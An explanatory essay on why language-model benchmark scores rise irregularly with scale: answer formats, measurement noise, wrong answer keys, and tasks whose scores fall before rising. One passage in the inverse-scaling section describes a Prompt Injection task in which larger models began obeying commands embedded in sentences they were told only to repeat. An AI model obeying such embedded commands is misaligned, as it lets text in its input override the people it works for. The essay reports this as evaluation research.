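### Why small models fail when asked for a letter

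In the letter format, every item has the same four possible answers, and a model may prefer one of them whatever the question is, much as a student might always guess A when unsure. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the letters' underlying probabilities differ significantly on MMLU and that these differences affect scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that the preference for A is particularly strong in smaller models.

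Suppose a small model that has learned nothing about a subject gives A a probability of 0.4 and the other three letters 0.2 each. Learning about the subject increases the weight of the correct letter. Until that weight has doubled, the model still picks A every time and scores 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread over the letters. Once the weight has more than doubled on every item, the model scores 100%. On a real benchmark, the weights would differ between items, so the rise would be less abrupt. But a small model could still learn a good deal about the subject without scoring above chance, however many items the test had.

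When the full answer texts are scored, a model can't favour a particular letter, and it only has to assign "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" as a continuation. Researchers often call this the cloze format, after fill-in-the-gap exercises. *OLMES* describes it as an unnatural way to ask a multiple-choice question, but one that smaller base models need.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the formats on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the letter format, MMLU accuracy stayed close to chance up to roughly 10^22 operations of training compute, about the level of Pythia 6.9B, and then rose fairly sharply. With full texts, accuracy on the same questions rose more smoothly and was easier to predict.

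In the invented example with the letter A, the all-or-nothing scoring produces the jump, and a Brier score would remove it because the correct letter's share rises gradually. But the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched to the Brier score, so the ability to answer by letter itself seems to develop quite suddenly.

They also took models trained before November 2023 and trained them further on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. After 64,000 examples, accuracy on MMLU began to rise above chance at 5.6 × 10^20 operations instead of 1.3 × 10^22, a reduction of more than twentyfold. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of compute accounted for 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. So little training is unlikely to have taught the models much about MMLU's 57 subjects, and most of the change probably came from learning the multiple-choice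 format.

The model size at which answering by letter starts to work depends on the training text. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, written for a competition on evaluating models early in training, reports that MMLU is informative mainly for models with more than a billion parameters, well below the 6.9 billion in the Pythia comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that when models had to answer by letter, those trained after November 2023 scored 12 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 11 points higher on HellaSwag than older models with the same compute. When the full answer texts were used instead, the differences were about one point or less. The researchers attribute this to developers including more exam-like material in pretraining. Anyone fitting a curve through models from different years would mistake this gain for an effect of scale.

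### A change of format can look like a jump

OLMES deals with the problem by having the evaluator run both formats, one that scores the full text of each answer and one that scores only its letter, and report the higher score. On ARC-Challenge under OLMES, Meta's Llama 2 scores 54.2% with 7 billion parameters, using full texts, and 67.3% with 13 billion, using letters. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scores 79.3%, also using letters.

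Taking the higher score is fair to each model because it credits knowledge that the other format would hide, but it is less suitable for forecasting. The small models' scores all come from the full-text format, while the large models' scores come from the letter format. Someone who extends the small models' curve therefore has no data on the format used to score the large model, and the 13-point difference between the two Llama 2 models can't be attributed to size alone. Ai2's *olmo eval* describes OLMES as the basis for evaluating the institute's open models from Olmo to Tulu, so the problem affects a widely used set of results.

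Keeping to full texts at every size avoids the switch, but that format also has a problem in large models. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, points out that some questions make little sense without the options. In one example, the task is to choose the thing with the greatest mass, and "puppy" is a good answer if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard but not if they include an elephant. Borchmann classed 31% of ARC-Challenge items as hard to answer without seeing the options.

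The table gives some of Borchmann's results on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Options considered separately | All options in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 82% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 93% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67% | 91% |
| Mistral Large | 67% | 95% |

The three Mistral models' scores differ by only one point when the answer options are presented separately, but by ten points when they are presented together. A forecaster who had only the scores for separate options might conclude that progress on the benchmark had nearly stopped.

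Alternative wordings cause problems when a benchmark scores the full text of each answer option, as they do with exact match. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even when either would be correct. If a larger model starts to favour "PC" but the benchmark lists "computer", the probability of the listed answer can fall even as the model's knowledge improves. This can also distort the log-probability of the correct option, which follows compute closely on most items.

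Developers have also changed formats without drawing attention to it. Borchmann reran the tests both ways, checked which result matched the published figure, and concluded that Meta switched between Llama 2 and Llama 3 from presenting each option separately to showing them all together. Mistral and DeepSeek appear to have made the same change. A plot of the companies' reported ARC-Challenge scores against compute will show a jump at that point, and much of it will come from the new prompt. Borchmann recommends showing the options together on nearly all multiple-choice tests, except those such as HellaSwag where the task is to continue a text. That is reasonable for measuring what large models can do, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend scoring the full text of each answer when the aim is to predict large models' scores from small ones.

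### What the account leaves open for generated answers

Schaeffer and colleagues studied only tests in which the evaluator reads the probabilities the model assigns to listed options. In many current tests, the model writes out an answer, often after long reasoning, and a person or program marks it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that scores from the two kinds of test often do not match.

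Some written tests still show the options, and a model can rule out the implausible ones or work backwards from them. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options, and found that models built for reasoning were especially good at exploiting them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. A well-chosen set of wrong options can therefore raise a model's score, and the formulas above do not account for this. A forecast fitted to such scores may also not hold for the same questions without options.

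A task without answer options has no short list of wrong answers to model. The chance of success is the total probability of every text the marker would accept, and a mathematics problem can have a very large number of acceptable solutions. The probability of one reference solution is only a small part of that total and may change differently from it.

Yet scores can also be irregular on tests without answer options, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern there as on MMLU, with scores near zero up to a certain amount of compute and a fairly sharp rise afterwards. Models trained after November 2023 scored 19 points higher on average than older ones with the same compute, but the difference shrank to half a point after all the models had trained on the same mathematics problems. Wrong options can't have caused any of this, and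 familiarity with the kind of task seems to explain much of it.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, try to predict such scores directly. They use the pass rate over k attempts on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems, and one of their three formulas is

−log(pass@k) = E_0(k) + C_0(k) × C^(−α(k))

Here C is training compute, and E_0, C_0 and α are numbers fitted separately for each k. The equation has the same form as a scaling law for loss, with a part that shrinks as compute grows and a part that doesn't. It describes the benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't predict which wrong answers a model is likely to write or when models will start to solve a particular problem.

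## How much of the irregularity is noise?

Benchmark scores are partly noise. A model would score slightly differently with another sample of questions, a different random initialization, a slightly earlier checkpoint, or a reworded prompt. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Most of these sources of noise scatter the points around a task's curve even when the underlying ability grows smoothly. Noise could account for nearly all of the forecast error on some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, but very little of it on others, such as ARC-Challenge.

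### A limited number of questions

Suppose a model can answer a fraction p of all questions of some kind, and a benchmark contains a random sample of n of them. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score and p:

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a measured accuracy is largest when the true accuracy p is 0.5. At that accuracy, it is sqrt(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, with 1,000 questions and 3.5 points with 200. Halving the error requires four times as many questions.

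Whether an error of 3.5 points is large depends on how much scores improve from one model size to the next. If scores on a hypothetical benchmark rise steadily from 30% to 70% while training compute grows a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, each doubling adds about 4 points. The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone, by a factor of about 1.4 if the errors are independent. With 200 questions, the error in the difference is about 5 points, so a model with twice the compute would score lower than the smaller model about one time in five. With 1,000 questions, this would happen about one time in 27.

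The problem is worse for small models. When a model is still close to guessing on four-option questions, doubling compute may raise accuracy by only one percentage point, and a benchmark needs roughly 15,000 questions for a gain that small to be twice its standard error. MMLU, one of the largest standard benchmarks, has 14,042. A flat or jagged line near 25% is therefore weak evidence that a task has no trend, which is another reason for caution about the tasks that Lourie and colleagues called trendless.

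The formula can overstate the noise in the curve for a series of models, because they all take the same test. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score and leaves the shape of the curve mostly intact. But Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that scores from repeated evaluations often vary more than this kind of formula predicts, especially when models work as agents.

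### Seeds, prompts and checkpoints

Training starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured how the seed affects benchmark scores in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed, and tested 21 checkpoints of each.

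The table gives some of their results. The fourth column gives standard errors, calculated from their 95% confidence intervals, and the last gives the standard deviation between seeds, both in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score | Error from the sample of questions | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
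| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, answer letters | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, full answer texts | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Madaan and colleagues point out that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval, but that interval extends about two standard errors to each side. In the same units, the seeds mattered more than the sample of questions on five benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and the letter version of MMLU. On MMLU the models were still guessing, and a small change in which letter a model prefers can alter thousands of answers. This is probably why such a long test still gave unsteady scores.

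The prompt format affected scores much more than the seed did. The same ten models scored almost 12 points higher on MMLU when the evaluators compared full answer texts instead of letters. Scores in the full-text format also rose steadily during training, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between score and training time, compared with 0.09 for letters. When Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score with letters jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook its score with full texts.

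Even the strongest models answer inconsistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple questions in groups of four related prompts. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts.

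The choice of checkpoint adds further variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. They also trained 20 models of this size, ten with different seeds and ten with the training text in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint also tended to vary more between seeds (R² of 0.82) and between orders (R² of 0.86). Variation between checkpoints is easier to measure because it requires only one training run, while measuring variation between seeds requires many.

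### Does noise explain failed forecasts?

Heineman and colleagues wanted a cheap way to tell which benchmarks are worth using in small experiments. They define

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoint scores / their mean

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

and call signal divided by noise the signal-to-noise ratio. For models trained with about as much compute as a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the OLMo 2 family, HellaSwag has a signal of 0.180 and a noise of 0.005, for a ratio of about 40. BoolQ's ratio is about 5. The ratios change with scale. At 32 billion parameters HellaSwag's falls to 8, because strong models all score about the same, while the ratio for the MATH problems rises from 2 to 10.

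Madaan and colleagues had used a simpler ratio, the average score divided by the standard deviation between seeds. This ratio is a fairly high 52 for the letter version of MMLU, even though the models were guessing. A steady score is of little use if good and bad models both get it, and the newer definition accounts for this.

Heineman and colleagues tested the signal-to-noise ratio on 30 benchmarks, using 465 models and checkpoints with up to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they compared models trained on 25 different datasets and checked, for each pair of datasets, whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. The share of pairs for which this held on a benchmark had a correlation of 0.79 with the benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio, and hardly any with its signal or noise alone.

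In the other experiment, they fitted curves to 25 small models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. They compared the forecast error with noise alone rather than with the ratio. This is reasonable because differences between rival models don't matter when there is only one series. The correlation was 0.65, so noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks. That figure may be too high, because error and noise are both measured as fractions of the model's score. A task with a very low score therefore tends to have a large value for each, whether or not noise caused the error.

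The table below compares the two quantities for each benchmark. All figures are percentages of the 13-billion-parameter model's score. The last column shows the error when Heineman and colleagues fitted the curve to averages of each small model's last five checkpoints instead of to its final checkpoint.

| Benchmark | Noise in the large model | Forecast error | Error with averaged small models |
|---|---|---|---|
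| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SocialIQA | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| BoolQ | 1.3 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| GSM8K | 3.7 | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 24.0 | 27.6 |

On HellaSwag and SocialIQA, the prediction errors are about the size of the noise in the large model's score, so a better curve could hardly reduce them. On GSM8K, about half of the error disappears once the small models' scores are less noisy. On ARC-Challenge, the error is nine times the noise and averaging does not reduce it, which suggests that the curve itself was wrong. Krajewski and colleagues forecast ARC-Challenge to within 0.7 points with a different setup, so its scores are not too random to predict.

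Each benchmark has only one forecast, so some of these differences, such as the worse result on HumanEval, may be luck. Averaging checkpoints also doesn't remove other noise, such as the effect of a small model's random seed, which can shift the scores of all its checkpoints.

### What reduces the noise?

Averaging checkpoints takes little extra work, since developers usually save them anyway. It lowered the forecast error on 20 of the 30 tasks. It helped less with choosing between training texts, where the share of correct choices rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag and from 91.5% to 91.6% on MMLU.

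Adding questions to a benchmark helps up to a point. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of six benchmarks and found clear gains up to about 1,000 questions, then diminishing returns on some of the benchmarks. Their largest benchmark, with more than 30,000 questions written by a language model from Wikipedia articles, was noisier than 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

Extra questions cannot remove the variation that comes from the model. If chance events in training move a model's ability by 1 point, and the sample of questions adds its own independent error, the total at p = 0.5 is

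total error = sqrt(0.01² + 0.25 / n)

The total error is 1.9 points with 1,000 questions, 1.1 with 10,000 and 1.0 with 100,000. Beyond about 10,000 questions, nearly all of the error comes from the training run.

A smaller test can even be better if its questions are well chosen. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16. Choosing between training texts by scores on the shorter test gave the right answer 2.6 percentage points more often than using the full test. But the shorter test covers fewer subjects, which could change which model ranks first. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings on MMLU differ substantially from subject to subject.

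Questions that distinguish well between current models may not do so for future ones. Madaan and colleagues calculated how well each question distinguished better models from worse ones, first among weaker models and then among the 14 best of their 70. On GSM8K, the two sets of values had a correlation of −0.30. They advise against using this kind of question analysis to reduce variance.

The largest gains came from changing the score. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy and pass rates with bits per byte, the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and reduced forecast error on 73% of the benchmarks. Forecast error fell partly because the probability of one reference answer is easier to predict, but a developer who wants to know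 how many problems the model will solve still has to convert that probability. In the ten runs by Madaan and colleagues, the loss on GSM8K's reference answers also improved less steadily during training than accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.30 against 0.74.

### When training runs fall into two groups

The standard error describes scatter around a typical value, but on some tasks the scores don't cluster around one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into a group that had learned to handle the longer numbers and a group that hadn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped abruptly.

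Researchers usually train one model per size, so they see one draw from each of these distributions. The curve jumps when the draws for two neighbouring sizes come from different groups, and looks smooth when they come from the same group. On a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick out some seeds that gave a nearly straight line and others that gave a sudden breakthrough, although the training data and settings were identical.

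Suppose that at some size 60% of runs score 90% and the rest score 10%. The mean is 58%, although no run gets that score. At the next size 70% succeed, so the mean is 66%. A forecaster who predicted that mean exactly would still be wrong by 24 points if the developer's single large run succeeded and by 56 if it failed. More test questions would not help, because they would only show more precisely which group the run belongs to. The forecaster needs to estimate the probability of success, and the standard-error formula applies to that estimate with training runs in place of questions. If the probability is near 0.5, even 25 runs, more than anyone does for a frontier model, would leave a standard error of 10 percentage points.

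Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer in open Qwen2.5 models to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each setting. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model formed two groups. One group scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above chance. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about chance or better.

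The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule did not cause the split. Across the same 80 seeds, the distribution of loss on the training text, which is the loss that scaling laws predict, had a single smooth peak. Two runs in this experiment could therefore have similar training loss but differ sharply on MMLU.

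It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary pretraining. Zhao and colleagues retrained damaged copies of finished models on a narrow range of data, which may exaggerate the effect. In the ten full training runs by Madaan and colleagues, scores varied between seeds by about 2 points at most on all 13 benchmarks, so the runs did not split into widely separated groups. But Zhao and colleagues expect such groups to appear around the scale at which models first acquire a skill, and those ten models had not yet reached that scale for MMLU with letters. The 13-billion-parameter model's jump at 800 billion tokens would be a good case to examine, but Madaan and colleagues trained only one such model, so nobody knows whether another seed would have jumped at the same point.

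### Wrong answer keys

Averaging over runs does not remove errors in the answer key, because they are the same in every run. They are common in some parts of MMLU. A manual re-check found errors in 57% of the virology questions it covered. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a newer search by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who compared the answers of 12 models on 5,406 questions. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of those questions, and the search may have missed others.

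The effect on a curve depends on where the errors are. Suppose a fraction e of the keys on a four-option test is wrong, at random, and a model's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. A model with true accuracy a then gets a score of

score = a × (1 − 4e/3) + e/3

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that guesses still scores 25%, one with a true accuracy of 60% scores 57.7%, and a perfect one scores 95%. The curve is slightly flatter but no more jagged, and the main danger is that forecasters will assume scores can reach 100%. If the wrong keys are mostly on hard questions, weak models' scores barely change, and the curve bends only when models become good enough to get those questions right, so progress seems to slow down when it hasn't.

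Heineman and colleagues checked whether incorrect answer keys also make a subject noisy. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so the evidence for a link is weak.

Faulty grading has made strong models look much weaker at physics than they are. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better, which looks like a plateau. But when Sous and colleagues had physicists re-grade leading physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations and models that were already close to the maximum score.

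Even experts who write new problems carefully make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra at first solved nearly 90% of them, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). The model disputed some of the official answers, and several of the physicists who had supplied them found small errors in their own calculations (Huxiu, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, 2026). The final score was 98%. That difference of about four problems cuts the failure rate from around 10% to 2%, and a curve fitted to the first score would have had far more room to rise.

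Checking only the disputed answers also biases the correction. It can raise a model's score but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the questions where the model agrees with a wrong key. This bias is unlikely to matter for long physics calculations, where two wrong answers rarely match, but on a four-option test a model that guesses will match a wrong key a quarter of the time.

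## Why do some scores fall before they rise?

On some tasks, scores fall over several model sizes in a row and then recover. More precise measurement reduces the random scatter in scores, but it makes these dips clearer. Lourie and colleagues labelled six of 46 tasks non-monotonic. On such tasks, a forecast made from small models can get even the direction of change wrong.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

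*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Entrants submitted at least 300 test items each, with plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored. The organisers then ran the items on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win just because of quirks in one model family. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes but no higher ones, partly because many entries did not show that the failure would matter in the real world.

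Wrong answer keys can't explain the results, because human checkers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the sampled items for every winning task.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. The table gives one winning task for each.

| Proposed cause | Example | Correct answer | Wrong answer that attracts larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | Memo Trap: finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the last word is "heavy" | Heavy | Fonder |
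| The model imitates mistakes in its training text | Modus Tollens: if John has a pet, it is a dog; John has no dog; does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
| An easier task resembles the real one | NeQA: is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or *not* a type of pigeon? | Pigeon | Dog |
| Solved examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect: David took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and won; was he right to take it? | No | Yes |

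The prompt for Hindsight Neglect contains ten solved examples. Every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses, so they fit the rule "a bet was right if it won" as well as the real rule. Small models follow neither rule and score about 50%. From around 10^22 operations of training compute, models start to score below 50%, apparently because they follow the wrong rule.

The four causes are supported mostly by their fit with the results. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the tasks after seeing the trends, and some trends have a simpler explanation. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens item is "Yes", so a model with a slight bias towards "No" on this kind of prompt gets nearly all of them wrong. The drop from near 100% in small models to near 0% in larger ones may reflect such a bias as much as bad logic.

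Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. The score is the model's loss on the correct output. Loss improved up to about 10^21 operations, as models learned to follow the pattern, and then got worse as they began to obey the commands. Someone who tested only the small models would have predicted that larger ones would resist this kind of attack better.

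### Larger models reversed some of the trends

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly five times as many as any model in the contest. When this model was included, scores fell and then rose with size on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still fell on four.

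The count of six relies on a lenient standard. Wei and colleagues tested only four PaLM sizes, so each upturn is based on the largest one or two models. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks.

Results from GPT-4 suggest that scores start to rise at different points for different tasks. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. GPT-4 also did well on Into the Unknown, a task about choosing useful new information, where PaLM's scores had kept falling. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 still scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

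Wei and colleagues speculate that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer, but they did not test this. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor, and a large one can ignore the distractor and do the real task.

A simple formula shows how this produces a U. Suppose each question has two options, and a model can do the real task on a share t of the questions and the distractor on a share d. It answers correctly when it can do the real task, wrongly when it can do only the distractor, and otherwise guesses. If the two abilities are independent,

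accuracy = t + (1 − t) × (1 − d) / 2

| | Small | Medium | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor task, d | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Real task, t | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 20% | 14.5% | 70% |

The first two scores depend only on d, because t is still zero, so no curve fitted to them can predict when t will start to rise. Forecasters usually fit power laws or simple S-shaped curves, which add to the problem because they move in only one direction. Fitted to the first three scores here, they would predict that the largest model does no better than the third.

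### Clues that a turn is coming

A model that scores far below chance must have learned something relevant to the task. If it gets 14.5% on two-option questions, where guessing would get about 50%, it can tell the options apart but usually prefers the wrong one.

Knowing the probable cause of a decline is only limited help in predicting whether scores will recover. McKenzie and colleagues think a recovery makes sense for tasks with a distractor or misleading examples, and is harder to predict for the other two causes. In the PaLM results, scores recovered or rose on four of the six tasks in the first group and three of the five in the second. With so few tasks, those proportions are practically the same.

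Changing the prompt is more promising. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, scores on each of the four remaining tasks either fell and then rose with model size or stayed flat. When the prompt also led the model to write out its reasoning before answering, PaLM models of every size solved Modus Tollens almost perfectly. The smaller models evidently had more of the required ability than their scores with the original prompt suggested.

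A forecaster could therefore test small models with several prompts and treat a large gap between the results as a warning that the usual score may reverse direction. The gap does not show when the score will reverse, and adding solved examples to a prompt can mislead. On Sig Figs, a task about rounding numbers, McKenzie and colleagues found that solved examples lowered the score of every model they tried them on.

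### Opposite trends can cancel out

A benchmark can also contain some questions on which scores rise with scale and others on which they fall. If the two trends cancel out, the average stays flat, and results from small models suggest that scale makes no difference.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for such groups in the results of 56 open models. They scored each answer as

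−(1 − q)²

where q is the choice-normalised probability of the correct option. A perfect answer scores 0, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.56. They then found the point at which a benchmark's accuracy starts to climb steeply, which for MMLU was about 3 × 10^22 operations. Each question's difficulty was its average score among the models below that point. Finally they sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions by difficulty into ten equal groups and drew a curve for each.

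Scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose for good. That second rise began at roughly the point where overall accuracy started to increase sharply. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six benchmarks with sudden jumps in accuracy.

The invented scores below show the cancellation. Each model has ten times the compute of the one before, and each half of the benchmark has 500 questions.

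| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 30% | 40% | 36% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Hard half | 20% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Whole benchmark | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 60% |

The overall score stays the same while compute grows a thousandfold, so a curve fitted to the first four models predicts 25% for the sixth, which actually scores 60%.

For the hard questions, Wu and Lo adopt the distractor explanation. In one of their examples, the question is where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option the lowest probability, 0.18 on average, and one of the options they favoured would be right without the "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a neural network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

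The way Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Their "easy" questions are the ones that small models got right, but small models mostly guess on MMLU, so the sorting depends largely on luck. The smallest model in their examples, Pythia with 70 million parameters, gave the letter D a probability of 0.48 and each other letter 0.17 on both a moral question and an algebra question, so it was evidently responding to the letters. As models grow and their guesses no longer follow the same patterns, scores in both groups move back towards the average. The easy group's scores therefore fall and the hard group's rise, even if the models' knowledge has not changed. A fairer test would measure difficulty with one set of models, draw the curves with another, and shuffle the order of the options.

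The results on other tasks fit this explanation too. Wu and Lo found no such pattern on ARC or HellaSwag, where scores improve steadily from small model sizes and guessing matters less. They suggest that models gradually learn to answer these kinds of questions and do not later lose the ability.

Whether performance falls before it rises also depends on the score used. When Wu and Lo used accuracy instead of their continuous score, the curve for easy questions kept its shape, but the clear U for hard questions disappeared. Accuracy in the hardest groups dropped to almost zero and stayed there. When they used the raw probability of the correct option, without dividing by the total for all the options, scores on the arithmetic and Persian-language benchmarks did not decline for either easy or hard questions.

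### Forecasting the rise with Slice-and-Sandwich

Even if sorting by difficulty creates some of the pattern, it might still help a forecaster. Wu and Lo turned it into a method called Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty, divide them into three groups, and set the middle group aside.
2. Fit a curve to the small models' scores on each of the outer groups. The hard group gets a quadratic, which can turn once, and the easy group a fifth-degree polynomial, which can turn up to four times.
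3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them, on the assumption that the overall score lies in between.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using a straight-line relation fitted to the small models.

The invented benchmark roughly illustrates this, although four models are too few to fit a fifth-degree curve. A cubic through the first four models' scores on the easy half predicts 60% for the sixth model, and a quadratic fitted to their scores on the hard half predicts 61%. The average, 61%, is almost exactly the sixth model's actual overall score, even though the first four models' overall scores were flat.

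But suppose the fourth model had scored 28% on the easy half instead of 30%. With 500 questions, that difference is about one standard error. The cubic would then predict 40% for the sixth model instead of 60%, and the overall forecast would fall from 61% to 51%. Without the fourth model, the quadratic for the hard half would predict an impossible 110%.

Wu and Lo fit their curves to many more models, which makes the curves steadier, but their higher-degree curves also forecast poorly. The fifth-degree curve failed on MMLU when they stopped the fit somewhat earlier, at 2 × 10^22 operations.

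With the preferred settings, the method predicted performance better than the usual S-shaped curve. On MMLU it predicted the steep rise in accuracy, which the S-shaped curve missed. On the arithmetic benchmark the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

Wu and Lo made these forecasts with knowledge that a real forecaster would lack. They chose the cutoff by looking at where accuracy began to rise sharply, so the fit included models only up to just before a rise they already knew about. They also chose the polynomials because they expected these shapes. A quadratic fitted to a score that is falling but levelling off always predicts a recovery, whether or not one is coming. Scores eventually rose on every benchmark they tried, so the tests don't show how often the method would predict a recovery that never comes.

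### Are stronger models worse at judging research?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) might seem to offer a new case of scores falling as models improve. It tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model has to choose the one that an experienced researcher rated higher. Of the 19 models tested, the best was Anthropic's Fable 5, which agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The others scored from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly different from guessing. They included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both are among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents.

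With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is 5.2 points, so about 95% of such models would score between 40% and 60%. The real range is probably wider because the pairs contain only 50 different proposals. One proposal can appear in ten pairs, so misjudging it can lower a model's score by several points. If the overlap makes the 92 pairs equivalent to only 46 independent ones, the range is 35% to 65%.

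If a newer model scored 42%, that would be weak evidence that models had become worse at judging research. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7 points if their errors are independent, so a drop of 8 points from one model to the next could easily be noise. TASTE would need about 400 independent pairs for a true accuracy of 45% to be two standard errors below chance.

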